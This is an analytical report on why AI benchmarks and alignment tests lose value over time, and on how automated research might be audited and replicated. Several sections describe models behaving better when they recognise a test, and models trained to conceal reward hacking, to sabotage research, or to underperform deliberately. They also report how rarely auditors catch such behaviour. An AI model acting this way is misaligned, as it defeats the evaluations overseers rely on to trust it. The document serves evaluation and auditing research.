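A sound test can also lose value when people need to know something it doesn't measure. Around 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, while agents now attempt jobs that take days. A project may also reject code that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have turned down many that passed. In 2024 the useful question was whether a model could fix the bug at all, but by 2026 people also needed to know whether the fix was good enough to keep.

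### When models recognise a test

Another weakness of alignment tests is that a model may behave better when it realises it is being tested. Models do think about how they will be graded. While working on one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This awareness does little harm on a coding test, since the model still has to write a repair that works, but it could make the score on an honesty test meaningless.

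Suppose that a model would deceive users in a share d of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test scenarios, the measured rate of deception is

d(1 − r)

If d is 10%, a model that recognises half the scenarios appears to deceive 5% of the time. A successor that is no more honest but recognises 80% of them would appear to deceive only 2% of the time, and a developer could easily mistake that drop for progress. Real models are unlikely to behave perfectly in every scenario they recognise, so the bias would usually be smaller, but it would still make them look more honest than they are.

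Keeping the answers secret does not solve this problem, because the model only needs a sign that the situation is artificial, such as the file name "scheming_test.py" in Bowkis and colleagues' example. Published tests may make later models better at spotting such signs, so an old alignment test could lose value even if no model has seen its exact scenarios.

### Effects on reviewers and tools

Some of these problems also affect reviewers' skills and replication tools, though usually less than they affect tests.

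| Cause | Reviewers' skills | Replication tools |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Little effect until agents' arguments become too hard to follow | None, since strong agents' results need rerunning too |
| Contamination | Agents trained on past verdicts may learn what reviewers miss | An agent may recall a published result instead of recomputing it |
| Errors found late | Reviewers may have learned from results that were wrong | A bug puts earlier reruns in doubt |
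| Change in what needs testing | Knowledge of particular methods dates faster than general judgement | New kinds of experiment need new tools, and old software stops running |
| Recognition | Agents may take more care over work they expect people to read | Little, if the tool reruns saved code |

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly old software becomes awkward to run. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, often because they need internet access or versions of other programs that no longer work together. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of them. Anthropic later got all 500 working, so maintenance can fix this kind of ageing.

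### A rule for ageing

If the value of a piece of work halves every h months, then work finished t months before anyone needs it keeps this share of its value:

2^(−t/h)

One rough way to estimate h for a test is to measure how quickly its share of unsolved problems falls. On SWE-bench Verified, that share fell from 66.8% to 19.1% in 18 months, halving about every 10 months. It fell faster on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the unsolved share halved about every four months.

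Suppose a team finishes a test in December 2026 but needs it in March 2028, OpenAI's target date. Over those 15 months, the test keeps 35% of its value if its half-life is 10 months, and only 7% if its half-life is four months. If the team finishes in September 2027 instead, the test keeps 66% or 35%. A reviewer's skills would lose much less value from being ready early if they had a half-life of ten years, which is only a guess. They would keep 92% of their value over the same 15 months.

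The rule misleads if people also use the work before the date in question. A test that people use from the day it is ready provides the equivalent of h/ln 2 months at full value over its life, or 14 months when h is 10. Finishing earlier doesn't reduce that total, but only moves the benefit to an earlier period, when the test may still be guiding decisions, as SWE-bench Verified did for a year and a half.

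A test's value can also drop suddenly or rise over time. A leak can destroy most of it in a day, while a test that every model fails may become more useful as models improve. FrontierMath regained some value when Epoch AI corrected it. Even a saturated test can work as a minimum standard, since a new model that fails it probably has something wrong with it. The rule also doesn't account for the harm of finishing late. By the rule, a team that aims to finish a week before the deadline keeps nearly all the test's value, but if the work runs late, the team may have no test ready for the decision.

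### Building the process as well as the tests

A set of test problems goes out of date faster than the materials and methods used to make it. OpenAI's rating guide, 50 labelled examples and method of training reviewers could all be reused for a new set, so a team could build materials like these early even if it writes most of the problems later.

But the process has to include checking the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's makers extracted its tasks automatically from the histories of software projects. OpenAI recommended the test in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% were unsolvable and that the maintainers never replied. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied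 solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off internet access.

Using problems newer than a model's training data reduces contamination. LiveCodeBench, another coding test, adds new problems over time, whereas SWE-bench's have stayed the same since 2023. First Proof also uses new questions in each round, but the best system solved more of them in October than in June. Problems also stop being new once models are trained on later data, so a team needs a steady supply, and a small field like alignment may not produce enough suitable research.

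Some teams avoid public material. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, and the best score in September was 38.8%. But the test has only ten tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task can move a score by up to ten points, and the test can't distinguish models of similar ability.

A reserve of unused problems, like FrontierMath's, helps to detect contamination but doesn't prevent saturation, because models still get better at solving problems that have been kept private. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 tests were private, which is too few to rule one out. Including some problems that are far too hard for current models would help, as would releasing the reserve in stages.

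### Scheduled re-audits

The audits of both coding tests came only after scores had reached about 80%. It would be better to schedule re-audits in advance, and to add one whenever progress stalls or a model solves a problem that reviewers thought impossible. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second score would let readers see how much the errors matter without waiting for a new version. Epoch AI has started auditing benchmarks for others through Benchmark Reviews, which it announced in October.

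AI is reducing the labor these audits require. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined them, and a researcher who read the agents' findings judged 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken. The engineers were especially likely to notice tests that let incomplete work pass. Such flaws make a model look better than it is, so they are the worst ones to miss in a safety test. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so more errors may remain.

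The newest models may miss fewer errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI finds errors in economic studies of government policies. The best system's detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error each and doesn't measure false alarms. Still, prices are falling so fast that a team should save part of its audit budget for later instead of spending it all before release.

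A re-audit of an alignment test should also check whether the newest model can tell the test scenarios from ordinary use. Researchers could mix test records with real ones, ask the model to sort them, and rewrite the scenarios it identifies most easily. Accurate sorting would be reason enough to replace the test, but poor sorting would not prove the test is safe to use, because the model could hide its ability to tell the records apart.

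## Alignment test problems whose answers are known

Alignment research seldom has an answer key like those of coding benchmarks, because nobody can look up whether a model is hiding an objective. Replicated studies from other sciences have known outcomes, but a checker's score on them may not predict performance on alignment work. Researchers can make a key for alignment in three ways: plant a flaw and see who finds it, use results that a model has not seen, or ask outsiders questions that only specialists can settle.

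### Models with a planted flaw

In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training had three days to investigate. Three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

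An auditor's success depends heavily on how well the model hides its flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easy case. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and an experienced auditor who read some of them sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because evidence from single conversations got lost among thousands.

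*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder contest between two teams from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained two models to underperform deliberately on tests and gave three others harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. The other team had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too.

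People who have learned the answer can't repeat such a contest. AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator and more models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models. They measured how often the investigator identified the behaviour within ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs through conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool. Averaged over all tools, its success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on the training method.

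AuditBench, which has 11 authors, came out about a year after Anthropic's four-team experiment, so building it probably took less than a year. Claude wrote the training material, which came to 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour, depending on the method. Capable AI could shorten most of this work, but people still have to decide which flaws are worth planting.

Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the flaw easier to find. The training can also damage the model and make the flaw harder to find, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism*. They examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and some gave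 only a yes or no when asked to explain themselves. When they planted the same rules with a gentler method, one common interpretability tool got better at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most.

One remedy they propose is to blend the trained model's weights W₁ with the original weights W₀:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

A lower q, between 0 and 1, keeps the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour.

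A good score on planted flaws shows only that a checker can find flaws of that kind, made in that way. A bad score is also hard to generalise from. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so it may be harder to catch than one that developed the habit by accident.

### Research with a planted flaw

A reviewer of automated research has to find flaws in studies as well as in models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find flaws in studies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose ten new research questions. One expert researcher answered each honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion undetected. Twenty-five people then carried out 104 audits. For each project,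 they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record, AI help and unlimited computing power for rerunning experiments.

The auditors did little better than chance. They gave a sabotaged project a higher probability of sabotage than an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one probability cut-off, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects but also flagged 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they encountered, and no auditor found any part of 16 of the 33 flaws. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32%, although it could not run experiments.

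Combining reviewers helps in principle. With half marks for partial answers, the average audit scored 22%, while taking the best answer from each project's three to six audits gave a score of 47%. But someone would have to tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones. The auditors also look more reliable than they would if sabotage were rare, because half the test projects were sabotaged. If only 1% of real projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of the audits that raised an alarm would be right.

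This is the closest test so far to the job of reviewing automated research, and its results are discouraging. It has clear limits, since one person planted all the flaws and knew the honest results beforehand. Deliberate sabotage may also be harder to spot than an honest agent's mistakes. The auditors' experience varied, so a team of specialists might do better.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* had already proposed giving safety researchers faulty work in a blind test, but its author came to think that the design mostly wouldn't work. Redwood made it practical by using small projects that each took less than two weeks. At that rate, one researcher could produce all 22 versions in less than 44 weeks.

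### Results that no model has seen

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people finished after a model's training data ends. The checker sees the question and the method, and the actual result serves as the answer key. A good score is evidence of judgement only if the result is correct and has not leaked.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. At least one idea in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. An AI model extracted the pairs, and 16 students corrected them. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels that the students found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

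On 45 of the pairs, majority votes among groups of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on older results scored 64.4% on the same pairs and 77% on the full set. To check for leaks, the team also tested the system on 35 ideas that had never been public, and it scored 63.6%. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those ideas, so new results of this kind take a lot of work to produce.

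Bowkis and colleagues propose replaying a project's logs, which is closer to a reviewer's work than predicting a result is. They would give an agent the notes, code and drafts up to some point, then compare how it continues with what people did. *SciΠvot* (2026) uses a similar approach on completed projects that a senior researcher supervised from start to finish. At moments when that researcher corrected the plan, a checker chooses between two plans without knowing what happened next. The project's later work is evidence that the correction was useful, but it can't show that the rejected plan would have failed.

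Even when the known answer is a real experimental result, it can be noisy. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Rerunning 24 experiments nine times each showed that chance variation alone would give a perfect forecaster an average error of at least 0.211 on the test's scale.

It is also hard to confirm that a model has not already seen the answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that Qwen3, its main model, has no publicly documented cut-off date. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a model may have encountered a result indirectly even if the paper was published after the model's cut-off date. It therefore included a test in which models forecast the results of newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. In *rTaste* (2026), agents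 instead propose small new experiments based on a recent paper and forecast the outcomes, which the researchers compare with the actual results. This quickly produces answers that models can't have seen, but only for questions that a small experiment can settle.

Larger projects have to prepare from the beginning. Nobody can reliably reconstruct abandoned plans and failed runs that the team did not record, and once the paper is public, the next model may train on it. Suppose that a field finishes r suitable projects a month, that the model's training data ended g months ago, and that authors delay publication by d months. If they have been doing this for long enough, the number of unseen results is

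r(g + d)

With five projects a month and a six-month-old training cut-off, there are 30 unseen results if authors publish at once and 90 if they wait a year. Waiting also keeps safety findings from other researchers who could use them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-offs, which makes more results available without delaying publication. But testing an older model shows less about the one a developer plans to use.

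### Questions that only specialists can settle

Bowkis and colleagues also propose measuring how much AI help improves outsiders' judgement, which tests the method of checking more than the individual checker. If outsiders with AI help reach the specialists' answers and those without it don't, the result shows that the method can close a gap in knowledge.

Researchers at New York University tried this with people who could not program, according to *nyu code debates update postmortem*. In each of two small pilots, five judges had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Sometimes two AI models argued for opposite answers, and sometimes a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The team dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones. The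 test needs an AI that could mislead the judges, which today's models could probably do more easily.

Other trials have produced mixed results. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found no overall advantage for two simple ways of helping human judges. In its main experiment, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

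*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used weaker AI models as the judges. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. The critic made almost no difference in the other two, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge often summarised the criticism without checking it.

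The coding and logic questions in these trials have exact answers, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their result transfers to fuzzy tasks, which include the alignment judgements that matter most. Specialists can also agree on a wrong answer, in which case a method that helps outsiders copy them would still score well.

How experimenters create the gap also affects how long a test takes to prepare. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common shortcut, in which the judge answers questions about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without seeing it. This setup is quick, but the judge lacks only information, while someone reviewing highly capable AI may also lack the skill to follow its reasoning. A more realistic test takes longer because specialists first have to write questions and agree on the answers. Experimenters also need a supply of new judges, since people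 learn from the questions they have already seen.

### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a developer would rely on a checker that is right 90% of the time, but not on one that is right 80% of the time. The developer gives the checker n problems and sets a pass mark. The score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) for a checker whose true accuracy is p. That is 0.4/√n at 80% and 0.3/√n at 90%.

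To keep the chance of passing the worse checker or failing the better one at about 5% each, the pass mark has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 80% and 1.645 below 90%:

0.8 + 1.645 × 0.4/√n = 0.9 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n

This gives √n = 1.645 × 0.7/0.1 = 11.5, so **the test needs about 133 problems**, with a pass mark of 114.

Comparing two checkers with each other takes more problems, because both scores vary. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each checker needs

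(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.1² = 196 problems

Both can take the same 196. If the better checker's mistakes are all ones that the worse checker also makes, about 80 are enough.

Most of the existing tests are too small. Redwood had 22 project versions, and Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including five from a practice round. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and four models with the same behaviour provide less evidence than four unrelated ones. Wen and colleagues' full set of pairs is large enough, but their comparison with experts used only 45 pairs. If the two sides' mistakes were independent, the 15.5-point gap could be due to chance.

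The 133 problems also measure only overall accuracy. A developer that wants the same assurance about flawed studies alone needs 133 flawed studies. Each takes up to two weeks to produce, so the full set would take up to 266 researcher-weeks, or about half a year for ten people. AI agents could do much of the experimental work, but the team would still need several people with different ideas about which flaws to plant.

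Testing outsiders by comparing 196 judgements made with AI help to 196 made without it requires 98 people if each judge answers four questions, as in the New York pilots. A well-funded team could probably recruit them within a few months.

The number of unseen results available depends on when projects start saving complete logs and holding back their results. If they start in January 2027, they will have 14 months before OpenAI's target date of March 2028. To supply 133 results by then, the field would have to finish nine or ten suitable projects a month.

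## PaperBench and replication by AI agents

If a project saves its code, data and logs, other people can also repeat it, and AI agents could do much of that work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well they can do it. It gives agents 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and asks them to reproduce the results from scratch.

### How PaperBench scores an attempt

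In PaperBench, an agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it may not look at their code. It has to write its own, along with a script that runs every experiment. The testers then run that script on a clean machine to distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in. They also searched the agents' logs for use of forbidden websites, found 10 violations in 646 runs, and gave the runs with violations a score of zero.

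A language model grades each attempt against a rubric that the agent never sees. The rubric is a tree, in which each requirement splits into narrower ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. One of the 20 papers introduced functional reward encoding (FRE), a method that lets a model take on new tasks from examples of what earns a reward. One path through its rubric runs like this:

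1. Reproduce the paper.
2. Implement its methods.
3. Build the FRE model.
4. Build the model's encoder–decoder network.
5. Build the encoder.
6. Make the encoder rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down.

The last step sorts rewards into numbered bins, so a rescaled reward of 0.7 goes into bin 22. The judge reads the agent's code and marks this requirement 1 or 0. Every requirement further up gets the weighted average of those directly below it:

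score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of each lower requirement and wᵢ is its weight. Implementing the methods has a weight of 3. If the only other branch were setting up the data, with a weight of 1, an agent that completed the set-up and half the methods would score (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5%.

Of the 437 final requirements in the FRE rubric, 306 cover whether the agent wrote the right code, 124 whether the code ran, and only seven whether the results match the paper. Across all 20 papers, about 7% of the 8,316 final requirements concern results. Starace and colleagues wanted to reward partial progress, which makes sense for measuring agents' abilities. But someone who needs to know whether a finding holds cares mostly about the results requirements, and a middling PaperBench score gives little indication of how many of them the agent met.

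### Weeks of work for each rubric

Writing the rubrics took longer than any other part of PaperBench. Two engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. Each rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours of work. The team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help. The team also had difficulty training other people to write good rubrics, and the AI models of the time could not write reliable ones from start to finish.

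Assuming each rubric took 50 hours, the 20 rubrics took 1,000 hours. At the same rate, rubrics for the 133 studies needed to test a checker would take 6,650 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work.

Grading was easier to automate. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, while OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66. Compared with human grades, o3-mini's F1 score was 0.83, while random marking scored 0.49. The F1 score accounts for both wrong passes and wrong fails.

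At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, then 24.4% in a version that stopped it from finishing early. Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also tried to replicate some of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 averaged 26.6%. o1 was ahead in the first hours but soon stopped improving, and people overtook it after about a day.

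### What agents can replicate in 2026

Those models are long out of date, but newer tests show that agents still often fail to replicate a paper from beginning to end. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Instead of a large rubric, it used one target number for each paper, chosen before any agent started. The number came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance.

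| Test | What the agent starts with | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM, run | Code, data and trained model | 41% reproduced |
| RECLAIM, retrain | Code and data | 27% reproduced |
| RECLAIM, reimplement | Paper and public data | 15% reproduced |
| PaperBenchX | A published paper's results to reproduce | 14% fully reproduced |
| FrontierCS 2 | Working code with the key part deleted | 58% beat the authors' version |

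RECLAIM tested four fairly cheap models, so the best models would probably do better. Many failures also look fixable. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

On PaperBenchX, the leading model GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), a Chinese press report. The report warns that in sciences without a proof checker like Lean, a matching number can come from the wrong physical model or from a simulation that stopped too soon. A replication tool therefore has to check both the number and how the agent got it.

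The same model did much better on FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the test's makers deleted the main contribution from each paper's code and gave agents five hours to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that agents benefit greatly from a working environment and a clear measure of success.

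For now, an agent's success in reproducing a result is stronger evidence for it than a failure is against it, because agents often fail to reproduce sound results. Suppose that half of all results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and wrongly appears to reproduce 5% of the others. A successful attempt then raises the chance that a result is sound from 50% to 89%, while a failed one lowers it only to 38%. If the agent could reproduce 94% of sound results, a failure would lower the chance to 6%.

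### People, ChatGPT and 103 teams

The 94% comes from an easier task, in which people reran code that the original authors had supplied. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks.

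| | People alone | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The difference between 94% and 91% could easily be due to chance. Teams with ChatGPT also found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This second difference matters more for checking research, because a result can reproduce perfectly even when the code is faulty. The teams with ChatGPT may have relied on it too much, but the experiment cannot show why they found fewer errors.

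All seven events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code, and had to pass everything through a chat window, a setup nobody would choose today. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what a well-designed autonomous system could do.

Newer models have changed the first task. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have nearly saturated CORE-Bench, a 2024 test of rerunning papers' released code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro applied an AI workflow to 4,452 sets of data and code from five leading economics journals (*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, September 2026). Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that human reproductions at top economics journals cost about $365 each. At that rate, having people do the same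 work would have cost about $1.6 million.

It is less clear whether newer models have closed the gap in finding major errors. The best AI verifier that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested in July 2026 found nearly all the errors in their benchmark, while the best models from five months earlier had missed one in six. But Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* about an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one. Repeating the 103-team trial with current agents would be the best way to settle this, and would take far less than the original nine months because agents need no events or travel.

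Measured failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The economics workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78% of the total. Brodeur et al. (2026), in a separate large project led by the Institute for Replication, found that more than 85% of published claims were reproducible from the original data and code. These figures can both be true because the first counts any article with a discrepancy anywhere, while the second counts individual claims.

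### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026 such a count became the subject of a public dispute. An anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published an AI audit of 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their work on inequality and wealth taxes. It listed 2,035 problems, classed 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number, and reported that 69% of the papers had at least one. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised it on his blog on 28 October.

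Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper separately, recomputing the main numbers from the authors' files where possible. A third agent then tried to refute each alleged problem, discarded those it refuted, and graded the rest. The audit was quick enough to include working papers that had appeared only in July.

According to Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Zucman called the publicity a hit job. He said that the two economists' code and data were public and that other researchers had scrutinised their work for years. The auditor shared neither data nor code. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, thought this was reason enough to ignore the audit.

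Anyone with the relevant documents can check some of the alleged problems, such as the audit's claim that one paper's estimate of £10 billion in revenue from a British wealth tax would be about £8 billion with figures from a study the paper cites. Others are disagreements about method. For example, the audit objects that another paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, when government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. More computing power will not settle who bears the tax, and the audit counts such disputes together with plain mistakes.

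The website also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. This may reflect bias in the papers, the grading, or both. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the paper's headline. An error that made the headline too weak would not undermine it, so the agent may have graded such errors as minor or ignored them. Outsiders cannot tell how much the grading contributed to the 97% without the full instructions and records.

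The 69% rate also lacks a baseline. *The Economist* and Refine, a research-checking company, checked 100 randomly chosen papers from the top five economics journals using AI and a brief human review, and found a grave error in one in ten. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's verifier found a severe error in 842 of 1,000 papers written by AI. The three rates come from different tools and definitions of a serious error, so comparing them doesn't show whether 69% is unusually high. Running the same audit on a random group of other economists would have been a simple way to get a baseline.

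An auditor who tries many analyses can also find a contradiction by luck. If a sound result has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent reanalyses, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Replication reflections*, a set of slides from 2026, calls this "negative fishing" and proposes that critics justify a new analysis before seeing its result. They could do this by showing that the new method would work better than the original even if the original authors' assumptions were true.

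Alignment research could easily produce similar disputes. If an outside group's agents reported 147 serious errors in a company's safety assessment a week before a release, the company would have reasons to dismiss the findings and the group would have reasons to defend them. Kelkar expects AI review to help when the two sides cooperate and to produce an endless series of papers and rebuttals when they don't.

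### When a replication means training a model again

Computing costs are small for most of the experiments in these tests. RECLAIM allowed each replication at most 96 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and priced each hour at $2, for a maximum of $192. At the same price, repeating all 1,601 training runs in Anthropic's August study, at about 30 minutes each, would cost roughly $1,600. The AI model doing the work can cost more than the chips. A 12-hour attempt by o1 at one PaperBench paper cost about $400 in 2025, plus $66 for grading. Prices have fallen since, but so has the cost of producing research. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated systems can write a complete paper for as little as $15.

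These tests are cheap partly because they exclude papers that are expensive to replicate. PaperBench left out any paper that needed several machines or a closed model such as Claude, which rules out a good deal of alignment research. If a study depends on a model that 1,000 chips trained for 30 days, repeating the training once takes 720,000 chip-hours, or $1.44 million at $2 an hour. Repeating it three times to see whether the result depends on chance costs $4.3 million. Each repeat takes 30 days, no matter how fast the agent writes code.

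A replicator can cut the cost by testing the claim on a smaller model, as RECLAIM did where it could. But a finding about a small model may not hold for a large one, and whether it does is often the question in safety research. A replicator can also restart from a saved copy of the model. If the disputed part of the training used the last 2% of the computing time, repeating only that part would cost about $29,000. This would miss any problem that arose earlier, and it works only if the developer kept the copy and will let someone use it. Outsiders would probably have to do this work on the developer's own computers.

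### What can be built late

Building agents and the software around them can be left until later. Anyone who had built a replication system around GPT-4o in 2024 would have had to replace most of it by now, and general-purpose agents can now rerun papers' code without it. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests that a replication project that once took years may soon be one graduate student's summer project. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli want to build shared infrastructure for automated replication. They could write most of its code later, but a rough early version would show where replications get stuck.

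Criteria for success are harder to classify. RECLAIM used an AI model to read 1,000 papers and propose a target number for each, and people then audited a pool of 200. This process can be repeated every year. Criteria that consist of one number can therefore be written fairly late, but a PaperBench rubric takes weeks to write and needs an author who remembers why each detail matters. In automated research the author may be an agent, which can answer questions at once. But an agent trained to get results accepted might write criteria that its own results will pass, so an independent expert would still have to approve them, preferably before the experiment runs.

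An archive has to be built while the material still exists. Schwartz and colleagues could check thousands of economics papers in 2026 because journals had been collecting data and code for years, with some packages dating from 2000. Machine learning has a weaker record, as only a third of the papers in RECLAIM's sample came with code, data and a trained model. For automated research, the archive should also include copies of models saved during training, which make retraining affordable, and someone has to decide to pay for the storage.

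Rules for settling disputes also have to be agreed before a dispute starts, because afterwards each side knows which rules would help it. The rules would have to cover what an auditor must share, how long the original researchers have to reply, and who decides if the two sides still disagree. An AI model could draft them in an afternoon, but getting competing companies and their critics to accept them would still depend on how fast people can agree. In the cancer replication project, agreeing on the protocol with reviewers took 19 weeks on average, and the participants had much less at stake.

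## How much checking capacity automated research would need

Tools that rerun experiments cheaply also give people more findings to look into. In 2026, the maintainers of open-source software and the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received AI-assisted work faster than they could comfortably handle. Reviewers of automated research could face the same problem on a larger scale.

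### Two overloads in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. A public ledger tracks the flaws, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted its entries in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 entries were marked "fixed" and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The other 2,266 were duplicates, withdrawn entries or flaws that nobody had reported yet.

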